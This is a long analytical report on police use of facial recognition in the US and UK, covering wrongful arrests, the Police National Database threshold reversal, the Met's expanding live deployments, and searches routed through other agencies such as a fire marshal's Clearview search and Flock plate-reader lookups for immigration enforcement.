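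The calculation changes if the innocent suspect came from a face search. He is in the array because his face was among the closest to the culprit's out of hundreds of thousands of people. A witness might well pick him 50% of the time. The witness is now only 1.2 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so a pick raises the chance of guilt from 50% to just 55%. The witness may be honest and have a good memory, but has mostly repeated the software's comparison. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that such an array may in effect trick the witness. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

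Phone records and bank statements are more independent checks on a face match than witness identifications, because an innocent man's resemblance to the culprit does not make his phone any more likely to have been at the scene. Witness identifications are also weak evidence in general. More than a quarter of American exonerations since 1989, 986 cases, have involved a mistaken one, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. In *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society*, Greco (2025) told New York's council that staff alter the photographs they search with, and that the identification procedures that follow a match may be biased. Editing the photograph adds to the difficulty, because the search then finds people who resemble the edited picture.

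Asking someone who knows the suspect can also fail, though it should be more reliable because that person is not choosing among strangers. Maryland authorities arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022 for an assault on a bus driver, and police pressured a probation officer into confirming that he was the attacker. His wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer, who apologised and withdrew the statement.

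Real corroboration also catches mistakes unrelated to the software. In July 2024, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after a face search on an image from a bank's camera, and he spent three days in jail. The search had identified him correctly, so changing the match threshold or improving accuracy would not have prevented this. He had been in the bank that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. According to his lawyer, police never checked his accounts or the time stamp on the transaction, either of which would have cleared him.

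Police may also disregard evidence that points to somebody else. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks for a 2019 robbery after a face search, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to another potential suspect. The township later settled his lawsuit for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

### The police reply

After Legal Aid published its letter, an NYPD spokesperson told Amsterdam News that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" face recognition. The department gave Gothamist the same assurance (*Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*, 2025). Other departments gave the Post similar assurances but declined to provide documents to support them.

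The assurance may well be literally true. Police did not arrest Trevis Williams solely on a match, because they also had the array. Gatlin's arrest would also fit that reading. But if the assurance means that officers always have evidence independent of the match, Williams's case disproves it for New York, and the files of 15 departments disprove it for American police generally. The rule's wording allows both readings, which was Wessler's objection to such warnings.

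Police can point to cases where they kept the rule. Investigators used face recognition to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, then gathered phone location data and social media posts. The inquiry led to more than 1,200 convictions, but it had national attention and federal resources. A detective trying to identify a shoplifter from a blurred image has neither, and may have no phone data to request until there is a suspect. The contrast suggests that officers corroborate matches when a case justifies the time, and that the rule is weakest in ordinary cases, where face searches save the most work.

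Police can also point out that known errors are few. The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide by January 2025. Legal Aid says it has seen seven in New York over the past five years, during which the department probably ran more than 100,000 searches, if its 2025 volume was typical. But both figures are minimums. Few departments keep records of how they use the technology, and when the Post published, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose its use. Lima learned of the search in Gatlin's case because a police report happened to mention it. If police write only that they "identified" a defendant, he has no reason to ask about a search, and if he pleads guilty to avoid months in jail, his case will not be counted. Legal Aid found almost as many cases in one city as the Post found nationwide, which suggests that the national count was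 far too low.

### What New York's inspector general found

On 17 November 2026 New York's Department of Investigation published a report by its inspector general for the police. According to The Chief, the inspector general concluded that the NYPD largely complies with the POST Act, the city's surveillance disclosure law, but found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition. The Act mainly governs what the department must publish, so a force can comply with it even if staff don't follow some of the published rules. Nadia Shihata, the investigation commissioner, said there was room to "strengthen transparency and control" of the technology. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

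The most specific failing was that no supervisor approved about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches, although a supervisor must approve a match before it goes to a detective. A separate unit, the Facial Identification Section, ran about 26,000 searches in 2025. *Biometrics* (2026) gives both figures, relying on earlier press coverage. It is an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. Its total of about 8,700 unreviewed searches seems to be a mistake, because it is a third of 26,000 and so applies the Intelligence Division's failure rate to the other unit's searches. The real number depends on how many searches the Intelligence Division ran, and could be much smaller.

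Even without a total, a missed review in one search out of three is more informative than the Post's 65%, because it measures how often staff skipped a required step. Supervisors in that division approved about two searches in three, so staff often followed the rule, but not reliably. The match to Trevis Williams also came from an Intelligence Division unit, though the overall rate can't show whether a supervisor had approved that search.

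Such reviews are hard to sustain partly because there are so many searches. The Facial Identification Section's 26,000 searches come to about 100 every working day, and each match that staff send on takes up three people's time. But the reported lapse was in a different unit, so volume does not explain everything. Staff outside the specialist section may have had less training in the procedure or felt less bound by it, which would fit the inspector general's criticism of training.

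The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) had already examined the face recognition policy in depth. The NYPD rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations it received on the Act, including two on how it used and audited face recognition, Daily Dot reported. Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, later made NYPD records public. According to CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, the department stopped tracking the accuracy of its face recognition in 2015 after finding the error rates too high, but kept using it. In November 2023 the NYPD updated its published policy to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology". Better software makes wrong names rarer, but a force cannot know how many its detectives still receive unless it tracks its own results.

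### Trained eyes and second looks

Specialists are supposed to remove wrong names before a detective sees them, but this depends on their skill. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan, wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photographs as the man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop. She said under oath in 2023 that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips. She had compared the faces feature by feature, as the procedure requires. People are poor at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike, and a computer's ranking can mislead experts too. In a 2012 study by a neuroscientist at University College London, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with prints near the top of a computer-generated list.

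Some agencies have not required training. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2023 on seven law enforcement agencies in the justice and homeland security departments. All seven had begun using outside face recognition services without requiring staff to be trained in them, and staff ran about 60,000 searches while they had no such requirement. At the FBI, 196 people had used one such service and ten had completed the training. By April 2023 two of the seven agencies had made training compulsory. That September the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive barring enforcement action based solely on a match, but it has since dropped its department-wide limits, according to the campaign site Ban the Cams.

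British forces also rely heavily on human checks. An operator and then an investigating officer look at each retrospective match. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that the Information Commissioner's auditors found weaker compliance with data protection rules for retrospective searches than for live ones. One likely reason is that an officer at a live deployment can ask the person for a name and a document on the spot, whereas checking a retrospective match may take days of work.

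After tests showed that the software on the national database produced more false matches for some groups than others, the Home Office reported that police were "confident that established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from the bias. It still asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to inspect, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, and expected the inspection to start by the end of March 2026. Search logs can show whether an operator checked a match, but to find out whether a detective then treated it as a lead, inspectors have to open the case files and look for evidence that did not depend on the photograph.

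## When police loosen a rule, does evidence or pressure drive it?

Detectives who skip corroboration break a written rule, but police chiefs can change the rule to allow the practice. Supporters of self-imposed rules see such changes as learning, and critics see them as giving way to pressure. Four questions help to tell which explanation fits a particular change.

1. Before the change, did the force get new evidence about the tool's accuracy or the harm it does, and did that evidence support the change?
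2. Did the force publish the evidence, so that others could check it?
3. Who decided? People who lose arrests under a rule have a reason to undervalue it.
4. Did the force put another safeguard in the old rule's place?

The first question matters most. A force can learn from evidence that it keeps private, and the officers who use a tool may judge it better than anyone else. But a force that loosens a rule when the evidence favours keeping it has not learned from that evidence. The same questions apply when a force tightens a rule, since public anger can drive that change as easily as demand for arrests can drive a loosening.

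### The threshold on the Police National Database

The clearest British case concerns the similarity threshold for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs the case from National Police Chiefs' Council documents. Wilding works for Liberty Investigates, a newsroom that belongs to the campaign group Liberty, but the figures come from the council's own documents.

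The Home Office updated the search algorithm in 2021. Its tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Forces searched far more once the software improved, going from nearly 20,000 searches in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022 (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). In winter 2023 the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the system, alongside what it describes as work to "significantly increase" face searching.

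In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the image showed a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under. The chiefs' council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and a month later the council reversed its decision.

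According to the council's papers, the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender, but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them results of limited benefit.

The laboratory's published results show the errors the chiefs accepted by going back. The technology news site DIGIT reported that, in searches for people who were not in the database, the software wrongly returned somebody for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use, so outsiders cannot know exactly which of the laboratory's error rates apply to today's searches.

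### How many of the lost matches were true?

At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the lower threshold would give investigators at least one face in 14,000 searches (56%), and the higher threshold in 3,500 (14%). The higher threshold would remove the results of about 10,500 searches a month. The police have published nothing that establishes whether most of those results showed the culprit or a stranger. The forces had a strong complaint if most showed the culprit, because unsolved crimes have victims too. If most showed a stranger, the forces were asking to get back thousands of false leads.

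If every result at the higher threshold was correct, as in the laboratory's test at 0.90, the monthly figures fit two very different situations.

| | Few culprits in the database | Many culprits in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Share of culprits with a stored photograph | 15% | 55% |
| Right person returned at the old threshold | 3,800 | 13,700 |
| Wrong person returned at the old threshold | 10,200 | 300 |
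| Right person returned at the higher threshold | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| True matches lost | 300 | 10,200 |

Neither extreme is very plausible. In the first, the old threshold would have produced a wrong face in almost half of all searches for people who were not in the database, whereas the laboratory found that this happened in a third of such searches even at 0.70, the lowest setting in its results. In the second, the higher threshold would have missed three-quarters of the culprits it could have found, whereas the laboratory's miss rate at 0.90 was 8%. Blurred CCTV stills might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The truth probably lies between the two extremes, and a force could have found out where by following up a sample of the lost results.

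Figures from Police Scotland suggest that most candidates produce no match or lead. The force searched the national database 3,813 times in 2023–24, before the threshold changed, and got 57 positive matches or leads, or 1.5% of searches, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If 56% of the Scottish searches returned a face, as in the UK as a whole, officers looked through about 2,100 lists of candidates for those 57 results. Police Scotland may have recorded only some of its successes, and other forces may do better. But if the true rate is close to this, the 14% of searches that still returned a face at the higher threshold could have included most of the useful ones.

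Police can defend a low threshold even if most of the candidates it returns are wrong. In their account, the software produces a shortlist and trained people choose from it, so an operator can reject a wrong face in a few seconds, while a missing one may prevent a conviction. Doctors accept false alarms from sensitive screening tests for the same reason. The argument depends on the operators checking the candidates well. Pete Fussey, a researcher who has independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, discussed the episode with Wilding and Boffey and questioned whether the tool is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He added that wrong matches also waste police time.

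### What the chiefs put in the threshold's place

When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it pointed to the two human checks on every match, which it said had "always been in place". The police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments, but they added no new safeguard to replace the higher threshold. They relied on the same human checks that already existed when the chiefs decided that the bias needed a stronger remedy.

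The chiefs' council reported in November 2025 that forces knew of no wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database. Two months later Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers from Thames Valley Police showed him a picture of the suspect, another South Asian man, and laughed with him about how little the two men looked alike. Thames Valley Police later wrote that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied racial profiling, saying officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. The manual check had therefore taken place but had not caught the error. Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had arrested him by mistake in 2021 and kept the picture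 after releasing him without charge.

The police inspectorate has since carried out the inspection that the Home Office asked for. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's account, summarises the findings, which appeared in November 2026. Inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks, that forces did not always record their searches, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the chiefs raised the threshold. A lower threshold is one possible reason for the higher share, but the inspectors may also have counted searches on other systems, and the stock of photographs has changed.

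The inspectorate had itself added to the pressure to search. In spring 2025, about six months after the reversal, it urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to require that investigators check an investigation's images against the national database before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Such a rule sends the least promising images through the system along with the good ones, and reviewers have to assess all the results.

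For more than a year the police also kept the reversal from the people who scrutinise them. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" not to have heard earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Three police and crime commissioners and a deputy mayor, who hold local forces to account, complained through their association, the APCC (2025), that the failures "have been known for some time". They knew of nobody harmed by the bias but called this "more by luck than design".

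The reversal looks like erosion on all four questions. The new evidence on accuracy favoured the higher threshold. The only evidence against it was a fall in the number of results, with no count of how many had been right. The chiefs published neither piece of evidence. They made the decision themselves after complaints from the forces they lead, and they relied on existing checks.

A better algorithm may remove the dilemma. The Home Office has bought one from Idemia, and the laboratory found settings at which it searches accurately with no significant difference between demographic groups. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it in operation early in 2026. In November 2026 it said that forces could begin to adopt the algorithm "from next year", so the old software will have stayed in use for more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. The new system will also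 have a threshold, and the Home Office says that policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again want more results than the recommended setting gives them, police chiefs can lower the threshold again unless the promised statute or code prevents it.

### The Metropolitan Police, 2016 to 2026

The Metropolitan Police's rules for live facial recognition changed more gradually, and the evidence behind the changes is better. The force first tried the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 and ran ten test deployments up to 2019. It invited two researchers from Essex University, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, to observe. Their July 2019 report examined six of the tests. Of the 42 matches they could assess, they could confirm only eight, or 19%, as correct. The other 34 were not all proven errors, because officers dismissed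 some alerts and lost some people in the crowd. The researchers also warned it was "highly possible" that a court would find the deployments unlawful without explicit authority in domestic law.

The force nevertheless moved to operational use seven months later, on 11 February 2020, outside a shopping centre in Stratford, east London. The London Assembly's oversight committee had asked the mayor in 2018 to consider suspending the technology until it had a clear legal framework, and a House of Commons committee had called for police to stop using it. The decision was hard to justify as learning from the evidence available at the time.

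The expansion that followed had more evidence behind it. After the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020, forces paused live deployments for nearly two years. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that the Met and South Wales Police use and found what Wilding describes as a substantial improvement. The Met took this as proof that the system was free of bias. Fussey publicly disputed that, saying there was too little data to support the claim.

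The Met also raised its threshold. Its minimum had been 0.6, and since July 2024 it has used 0.64, the level the laboratory recommends, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police use the same figure and allow a lower one only if the officer applying gives a "full rationale". The Met had a published test and moved its rule in the direction the test indicated. Its case differs from that of the national database partly because the stricter setting seems to have taken little away from officers, as the Met's arrests kept growing after the change. On the national database, the stricter setting removed three out of every four results. No law prevents the Met from returning to 0.6.

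The Met loosened its practice much more on how often, where and why it uses the cameras. The fullest chronology is in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology, but she took her counts from police records. The Met deployed the cameras three times in 2020, not at all in 2021, six times in 2022, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025.

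The force could expand this far without breaking its policy because the policy is broad. It mainly allows use at crime hotspots, in security operations, and in places where officers expect to find a particular person. Hotspots are the usual choice, and the policy defines them as areas roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that police district. Because the comparison is within the district, even the quietest district always has hotspots. Since an area can qualify on either measure, between a quarter and a half of all such areas could qualify at any time. Officers may also rely on "operational experience" of where crime will happen. In a High Court challenge heard in January 2026, the claimants' lawyer argued that the permitted locations covered most of London's public spaces.

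Watchlists have grown as well. The policy requires officers to compile each list no more than 24 hours before a deployment and to delete it afterwards. Lists may include people wanted by the courts, people under court orders, and sex offenders whom the authorities are managing in the community. Garbett found that nearly every list was longer than the last. She infers that officers add names to a standing base list instead of choosing people likely to be in the area. The growth does not prove this, because officers could draw up a fresh list every day from a growing pool of wanted people. In either case, the 24-hour rule does little to limit the length of the lists.

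The purpose of some stops has shifted too. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, ten years after the first trial there, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Garbett reports that in 2025 the cameras led to 1,130 arrests and 925 stops with no further action. The 925 may include correct matches, since an officer can identify a registered offender and find nothing wrong. The police may see such checks as good supervision, but the public case for the cameras has mostly been about catching wanted people.

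In March 2025 the Met announced its first permanent live facial recognition cameras, on lampposts in Croydon, before any formal evaluation of the technology. Officers monitored the cameras remotely while colleagues in the street made the stops. The pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 173 arrests. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Wilding looked at earlier figures from the pilot and found that crime had risen in one of the areas where the cameras stood and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Some crime may have moved to neighbouring wards, though changes in a few wards over a few months could also be due to chance.

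The accuracy results from Croydon are very good. The Met counted one false alert among almost half a million faces, whereas the national guidance would allow one in every 1,000, or nearly 500. But according to *England* (2026), an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the force released these numbers in a press statement and withheld the full evaluation. When Statewatch asked for it, the Met said information on the project would be in its next annual report, due around October 2026.

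The Met kept widening its use of facial recognition while that report was pending. In May 2026 it used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, in an area of Camden that people were likely to pass through on their way to a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. It has also begun a six-month trial of handheld devices, which it limits to a small number of trained users in frontline and custody roles.

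The force took most of these decisions alone. Newham council voted in January 2023 to ask the Met not to use live face recognition in the borough, but the Met had used it there 31 more times by the time Garbett wrote. The mayor told her that nobody had submitted a business case for the technology, probably because the force did not count it as new investment, and that the Met does not collect figures on its cost. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods cost 53.9% more than one using the technology, measured in officer hours. The Met confirmed to Wilding that this calculation left out the price of the technology and the seriousness of the offences.

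So the Met has learned about accuracy, and it published the test that led it to a stricter threshold. A more accurate camera misidentifies fewer people, but accuracy alone can't determine whether the force should scan a protest or half the streets in a district. The force has offered arrest figures and some crime statistics on those questions, usually after it had expanded its use of the cameras.

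### Two rules that tightened

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after a study found racial bias, at a time when other forces were buying more camera vans. It used different live software, from Corsight AI, with a threshold of 55 on that product's own scale. The force commissioned two independent studies of bias, and they disagreed. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that one study found the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. This fault differs from the one in the national database. A system can identify each person correctly and still be unfair if it recognises wanted people from one group more reliably than the rest, because members of that group are then more likely to be stopped.

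Essex suspended deployments, although it could have relied on the more favourable study, and told Biometric Update that it was working with Corsight on the software and revising its own policies and procedures. The force had itself commissioned the evidence that led to the suspension. But the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited the force shortly afterwards, and senior officers who know an audit is coming have a good reason to deal with a problem first. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex had paused "before our audit" after identifying the risks. The public learned of the suspension from the regulator.

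Essex also gave up few arrests by pausing to fix its software. The force scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, by the Guardian's count, or little more than one a week. It was therefore under much less strain than the forces that lost three-quarters of their search results in the autumn of 2024.

The police department in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, went further and banned its own use of face recognition. Public opposition is the most likely cause. In 2025 the department had considered giving Biometrica 2.5 million booking photographs in return for free access to its search software, and residents objected at public meetings. No new finding about accuracy seems to have prompted the ban, so by the first of the four questions it came from pressure, though from the opposite direction to the complaints about the national database. That does not make the ban a mistake. Many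 of its supporters would object to the technology even if it never made mistakes, and a police department can reasonably decide that it needs the public's confidence more than the tool.

But the ban depends on continued opposition, because the department wrote the rule and could withdraw it after a run of unsolved shootings, much as some American legislatures have relaxed their own face recognition laws. The ban was still in force in September 2026, when *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) found that cases involving the department's earlier searches were still going through the courts. Defence lawyers there still have to find out whether a search led police to their client and how reliable it was.

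## Do the rules hold when another agency runs the search?

A police department that bans face recognition, as Milwaukee's did, can discipline only its own officers. The county sheriff, federal agents or police in the next town may have the banned tool, and an officer can often get a forbidden result just by emailing a contact there. In other cases, agencies pool their records in one database, and outsiders search it under their own rules. A private organisation may also run the system and send police the results.

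Officers are gaining more of these opportunities. For example, the Department of Homeland Security plans to give local police the face recognition app that immigration agents use (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

### A fire marshal's search in New York

In spring 2024, New York police were looking for a man suspected of throwing a rock at a pro-Israel demonstrator during a protest at Columbia University. The department's own face search, which covers only arrest and parole photographs, did not identify him. A detective then got help from a fire marshal, an investigator in the city's fire department, who had access to Clearview AI. That tool searches photographs gathered from the internet. The NYPD had used Clearview in the past, but its 2020 policy ruled that out, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pro-Palestinian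 protester arrested due to facial recognition tool*, which reproduces part of the original report by the news site The City.

In emails that later became evidence, the marshal told the detective on 3 June that he had run a picture "through our facial" and found someone who had graduated from Ossining High School in 2022. He added that he could get the driving licence photograph too if the detective could get a name. The detective sent a name, a date of birth and a licence number, and the marshal replied "Bingo". NYPD officers need special permission to see those licence records. Someone then altered the features in the photograph. Police put the altered version in a photo array, and a witness picked it.

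The man was Zuhdi Ahmed, a student at the City University of New York. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reports that Clearview had matched him to pictures of his school formal, a school play and his graduation. Prosecutors first charged him with felony assault as a hate crime and later reduced the charge to aggravated harassment, a misdemeanour.

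The policy at the time allowed the detective to search more widely with the approval of any one of three senior officials. An unsolved assault that detectives were treating as a hate crime might well have qualified. But a request to a senior official takes time and may be refused, while the marshal was willing to help immediately.

Judge Valentina Morales dismissed the case on 17 June 2025. She found that the steps in the emails "clearly contravene official NYPD policy", although no NYPD employee had run the search. She wrote that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". She therefore treated the policy as a limit on how NYPD detectives may identify a suspect, whoever runs the software.

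According to *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, the judge dismissed the charge because prosecutors had not properly disclosed their evidence and so were not ready for trial within the legal time limit, not because of the policy breach alone. The fire department's role was crucial to that reasoning. Because the marshal had used police powers, the judge counted his records as police records, which prosecutors must hand to the defence automatically. If prosecutors had disclosed everything on time, Ahmed might have had a much weaker claim to a dismissal. The judge's order ended one prosecution and did not require the police to change anything.

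The fire department had used Clearview since December 2022 and paid for it with Homeland Security grants, Amsterdam News reported. The POST Act does not apply to the fire department. In November 2024, Ahmed's lawyers at the Legal Aid Society asked the department for its contract with Clearview and its rules on face recognition. According to the Legal Aid Society (2025), the department set itself two deadlines, released nothing and ignored the appeals, so the society sued in July 2025.

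The NYPD revised its own policy in February 2026. It kept the ban on searching outside photographs and now requires all three senior officials to approve an exception, where the 2023 policy required only one. The written rule is stricter, but the NYPD gave the amended POST Act as its reason for the revision, not the ruling. If another agency asks the NYPD for a face search, the new policy requires staff to document the request and follow department procedure. It has no equivalent clause for requests the NYPD makes to other agencies, and it does not expressly forbid a detective from asking a fire marshal to run a wider search.

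In its August 2025 letter to the inspector general, the Legal Aid Society wrote that it had "reason to believe" a unit in the department's Intelligence Division sometimes searches photographs held by a regional anti-drug task force. The society did not know whether anyone had approved those searches.

### Private cameras in New Orleans

The city council, not the police, made the New Orleans rule. It is still a useful comparison because many critics of police discretion want elected bodies to set the limits.

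The New Orleans city council banned police use of face recognition in 2020. Police had been using the technology for years although the city did not allow it, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the council to reverse the ban, and in 2022 it passed an ordinance that let police run searches again. The ordinance limited searches to specific cases involving violent crime, according to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group.

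Meanwhile a nonprofit called Project NOLA, founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had been building its own camera network. Bolts, a magazine that covers local criminal justice, reported that Project NOLA buys and places the cameras, keeps the list of wanted faces and monitors the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. More than 200 of the cameras could recognise faces. When one found a possible match, an app sent an alert to police officers' phones.

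This went on for at least two years before the Washington Post reported it in May 2025 (Axios, *New Orleans may be first U.S. city*, 2025). The live scanning covered everyone who walked past, but the ordinance allowed searches only in particular cases. Sarah Whittington, advocacy director of the ACLU of Louisiana, told Michigan Public (2025) that the law did not allow live recognition "from a third-party entity". Lagarde replied that he had been open about the technology from the start and that his staff pass information to police only when it is serious enough, such as evidence of how often someone deals drugs and who is armed.

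Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025, while the Post was asking questions, after concluding that they probably broke the law. The police did not argue that using a private network exempted them from the ordinance. The suspension first covered the district that includes the French Quarter and became citywide a few weeks later, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

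Soon after the suspension, on 16 May, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and police used Project NOLA's cameras in the manhunt. Kirkpatrick then asked the council to change the law. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reported that she cited the escape and the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street that January, telling the council's criminal justice committee, "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert." She preferred a system that the city ran itself, without Project NOLA.

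A proposed ordinance would have let the police or a third party run live recognition, but barred using the data for immigration enforcement or against people seeking abortions. The council postponed the debate several times, and the sponsor, Councilman Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the measure in August 2025. His campaign said the city needed to study the measure's effects and a new state law on immigration enforcement. By December Project NOLA had reopened its network to the police, but the live alerts were still suspended and the 2022 ordinance still applied, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police*.

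The council's rule did not prevent two years of live alerts, but it did matter once reporters started asking about them. Kirkpatrick could not rewrite it the way Britain's police chiefs rewrote their threshold, and the councillors who could have rewritten it backed away from a public vote. Before the reporters' questions, the council had little chance of noticing a breach, because Project NOLA kept the watchlist and the footage. An auditor who looked only at police files would have missed much of what the cameras did.

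### Number plates and immigration enforcement

The best evidence on searches run by another agency comes from number-plate readers. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, had more than 40,000 cameras in over 5,000 American communities by mid-2025, according to Reason's *Florida used a nationwide surveillance camera network 250 times* (2025). Each police department decides who may search its cameras. It can share them with a named agency or turn on national lookup, which opens them to every agency in the country that has also turned it on, according to a Flock user guide quoted in 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*.

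404 Media reported in May 2025 that local officers were using national lookup for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE had no formal contract with Flock, but its agents could ask local officers to search the network for them. Many of those officers were following their own agency's rules. The Florida Highway Patrol ran more than 250 immigration searches between 13 March and 5 May 2025, in a state with more ICE partnerships than any other. Florida's wildlife police also searched regularly on ICE's behalf, and 404 Media found their searches in a log from Ball State University in Indiana (*Florida’s Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*).

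The conflict arises when such a search covers cameras in a place that forbids it. Illinois, Washington and California all restrict what police may do with plate data or how far they may help federal immigration agents. These are state laws, though some police departments have adopted similar rules of their own. Three sets of records show outside agencies gaining access anyway. The Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety’s license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025) used a log from the police in Danville, Illinois. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) used Washington records that researchers obtained. Techdirt's blog post *Cops Continue To Prove They Can’t Be Trusted With Surveillance Tech* (2026) quotes the results of the San Francisco police's May 2026 audit of their own network.

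| Cameras searched | Who wanted the data | How they got it | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danville, Illinois | ICE, judging by the search terms | Local police elsewhere used national lookup | 5 agencies in the Atlanta area alone |
| Washington state | US Border Patrol | Departments shared their cameras with it directly | At least 8 agencies |
| Washington state | US Border Patrol | It searched without the departments' explicit permission | At least 10 departments |
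| San Francisco | Federal and out-of-state agencies | A regional intelligence centre searched for them | 299 searches in about a year |

The figures count different things, so they do not add up to a national total. The causes also appear to differ. The eight Washington agencies had chosen to share with Border Patrol, so their own managers were responsible. At the other ten departments, the main cause was probably the way Flock had set up federal access. *CBP Quietly Used Flock's Camera System for Nationwide Vehicle Tracking* reports that Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, admitted the company had not created "distinct permissions and protocols" for federal users. Without them, a local chief could not easily keep federal agents out.

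Flock has since closed some of these routes. It says it has ended its pilot programmes with Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. Langley promised to label federal accounts so that local departments could recognise them. By February 2026 the company had also disabled national lookup for every agency in California.

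Those changes restrict who can log in, but they cannot stop an officer with a valid account from searching on another agency's behalf. NPR (2026) reported that researchers, journalists and officials who reviewed the logs had found local police apparently doing this, with "ICE" or "immigration" entered as the reason. In the San Francisco searches, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which pools information for police forces in the area, likewise used its legitimate access to the city's cameras on behalf of agencies that had none. Flock could truthfully say that no federal or out-of-state agency had direct access. San Francisco's police cut off the centre's access after the audit.

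### What the logs can and cannot show

These breaches can be counted because the software records every search. It prompts the officer to enter a reason or a case number, and any department can run what Flock calls a "Network Audit", which lists other agencies' searches of its cameras. A log from one small city in Illinois therefore contained searches by police in Georgia, and a reporter can sometimes discover a department's searches without that department's cooperation.

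Without such a log, investigators have to work through cases one at a time. The emails between the detective and the fire marshal came out only because Ahmed's lawyers fought for the evidence in a criminal case. In *DOI Examined Five Incidents* (2025), the New York City Department of Investigation reported that in one of the five, an NYPD officer broke the laws that limit help with civil immigration enforcement. It found that the NYPD's written policies complied with those laws, and the NYPD accepted all seven of its recommendations. But five incidents cannot show how often officers do such favours.

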